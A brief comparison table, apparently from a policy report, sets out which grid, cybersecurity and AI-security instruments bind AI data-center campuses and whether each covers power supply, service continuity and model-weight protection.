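"Power supply" here means the public grid, and "service continuity" means keeping the data center running.

| Instrument | Binding on an AI campus? | Power supply | Service continuity | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NERC's proposed CLO standards | Not until FERC approves them | Yes | No | No |
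| CIP standards | Binding on grid companies, probably not on the campus | Yes | Only by protecting the grid supply | No |
| Texas Senate Bill 6 | Yes, for new large loads in Texas | Yes | No | No |
| NIST's SP 800-82 and building advice | No | Partly, where utilities use it | Yes | Indirectly |
| IEC 62443 | Only through a contract or another law | Partly, where utilities use it | Yes | Indirectly |
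| NIS2 | Yes, for most companies selling data center or cloud services in the EU | Partly, through its rules for energy companies | Yes | Partly, as confidential data |
| NIST's draft SP 800-239 | No | No | Partly, for the computers only | Yes |
| FAI's recommendations | No | No | Partly, against sabotage of training | Yes |
| SL5 draft | No | No | A stated goal, but no rules for cooling | Yes |
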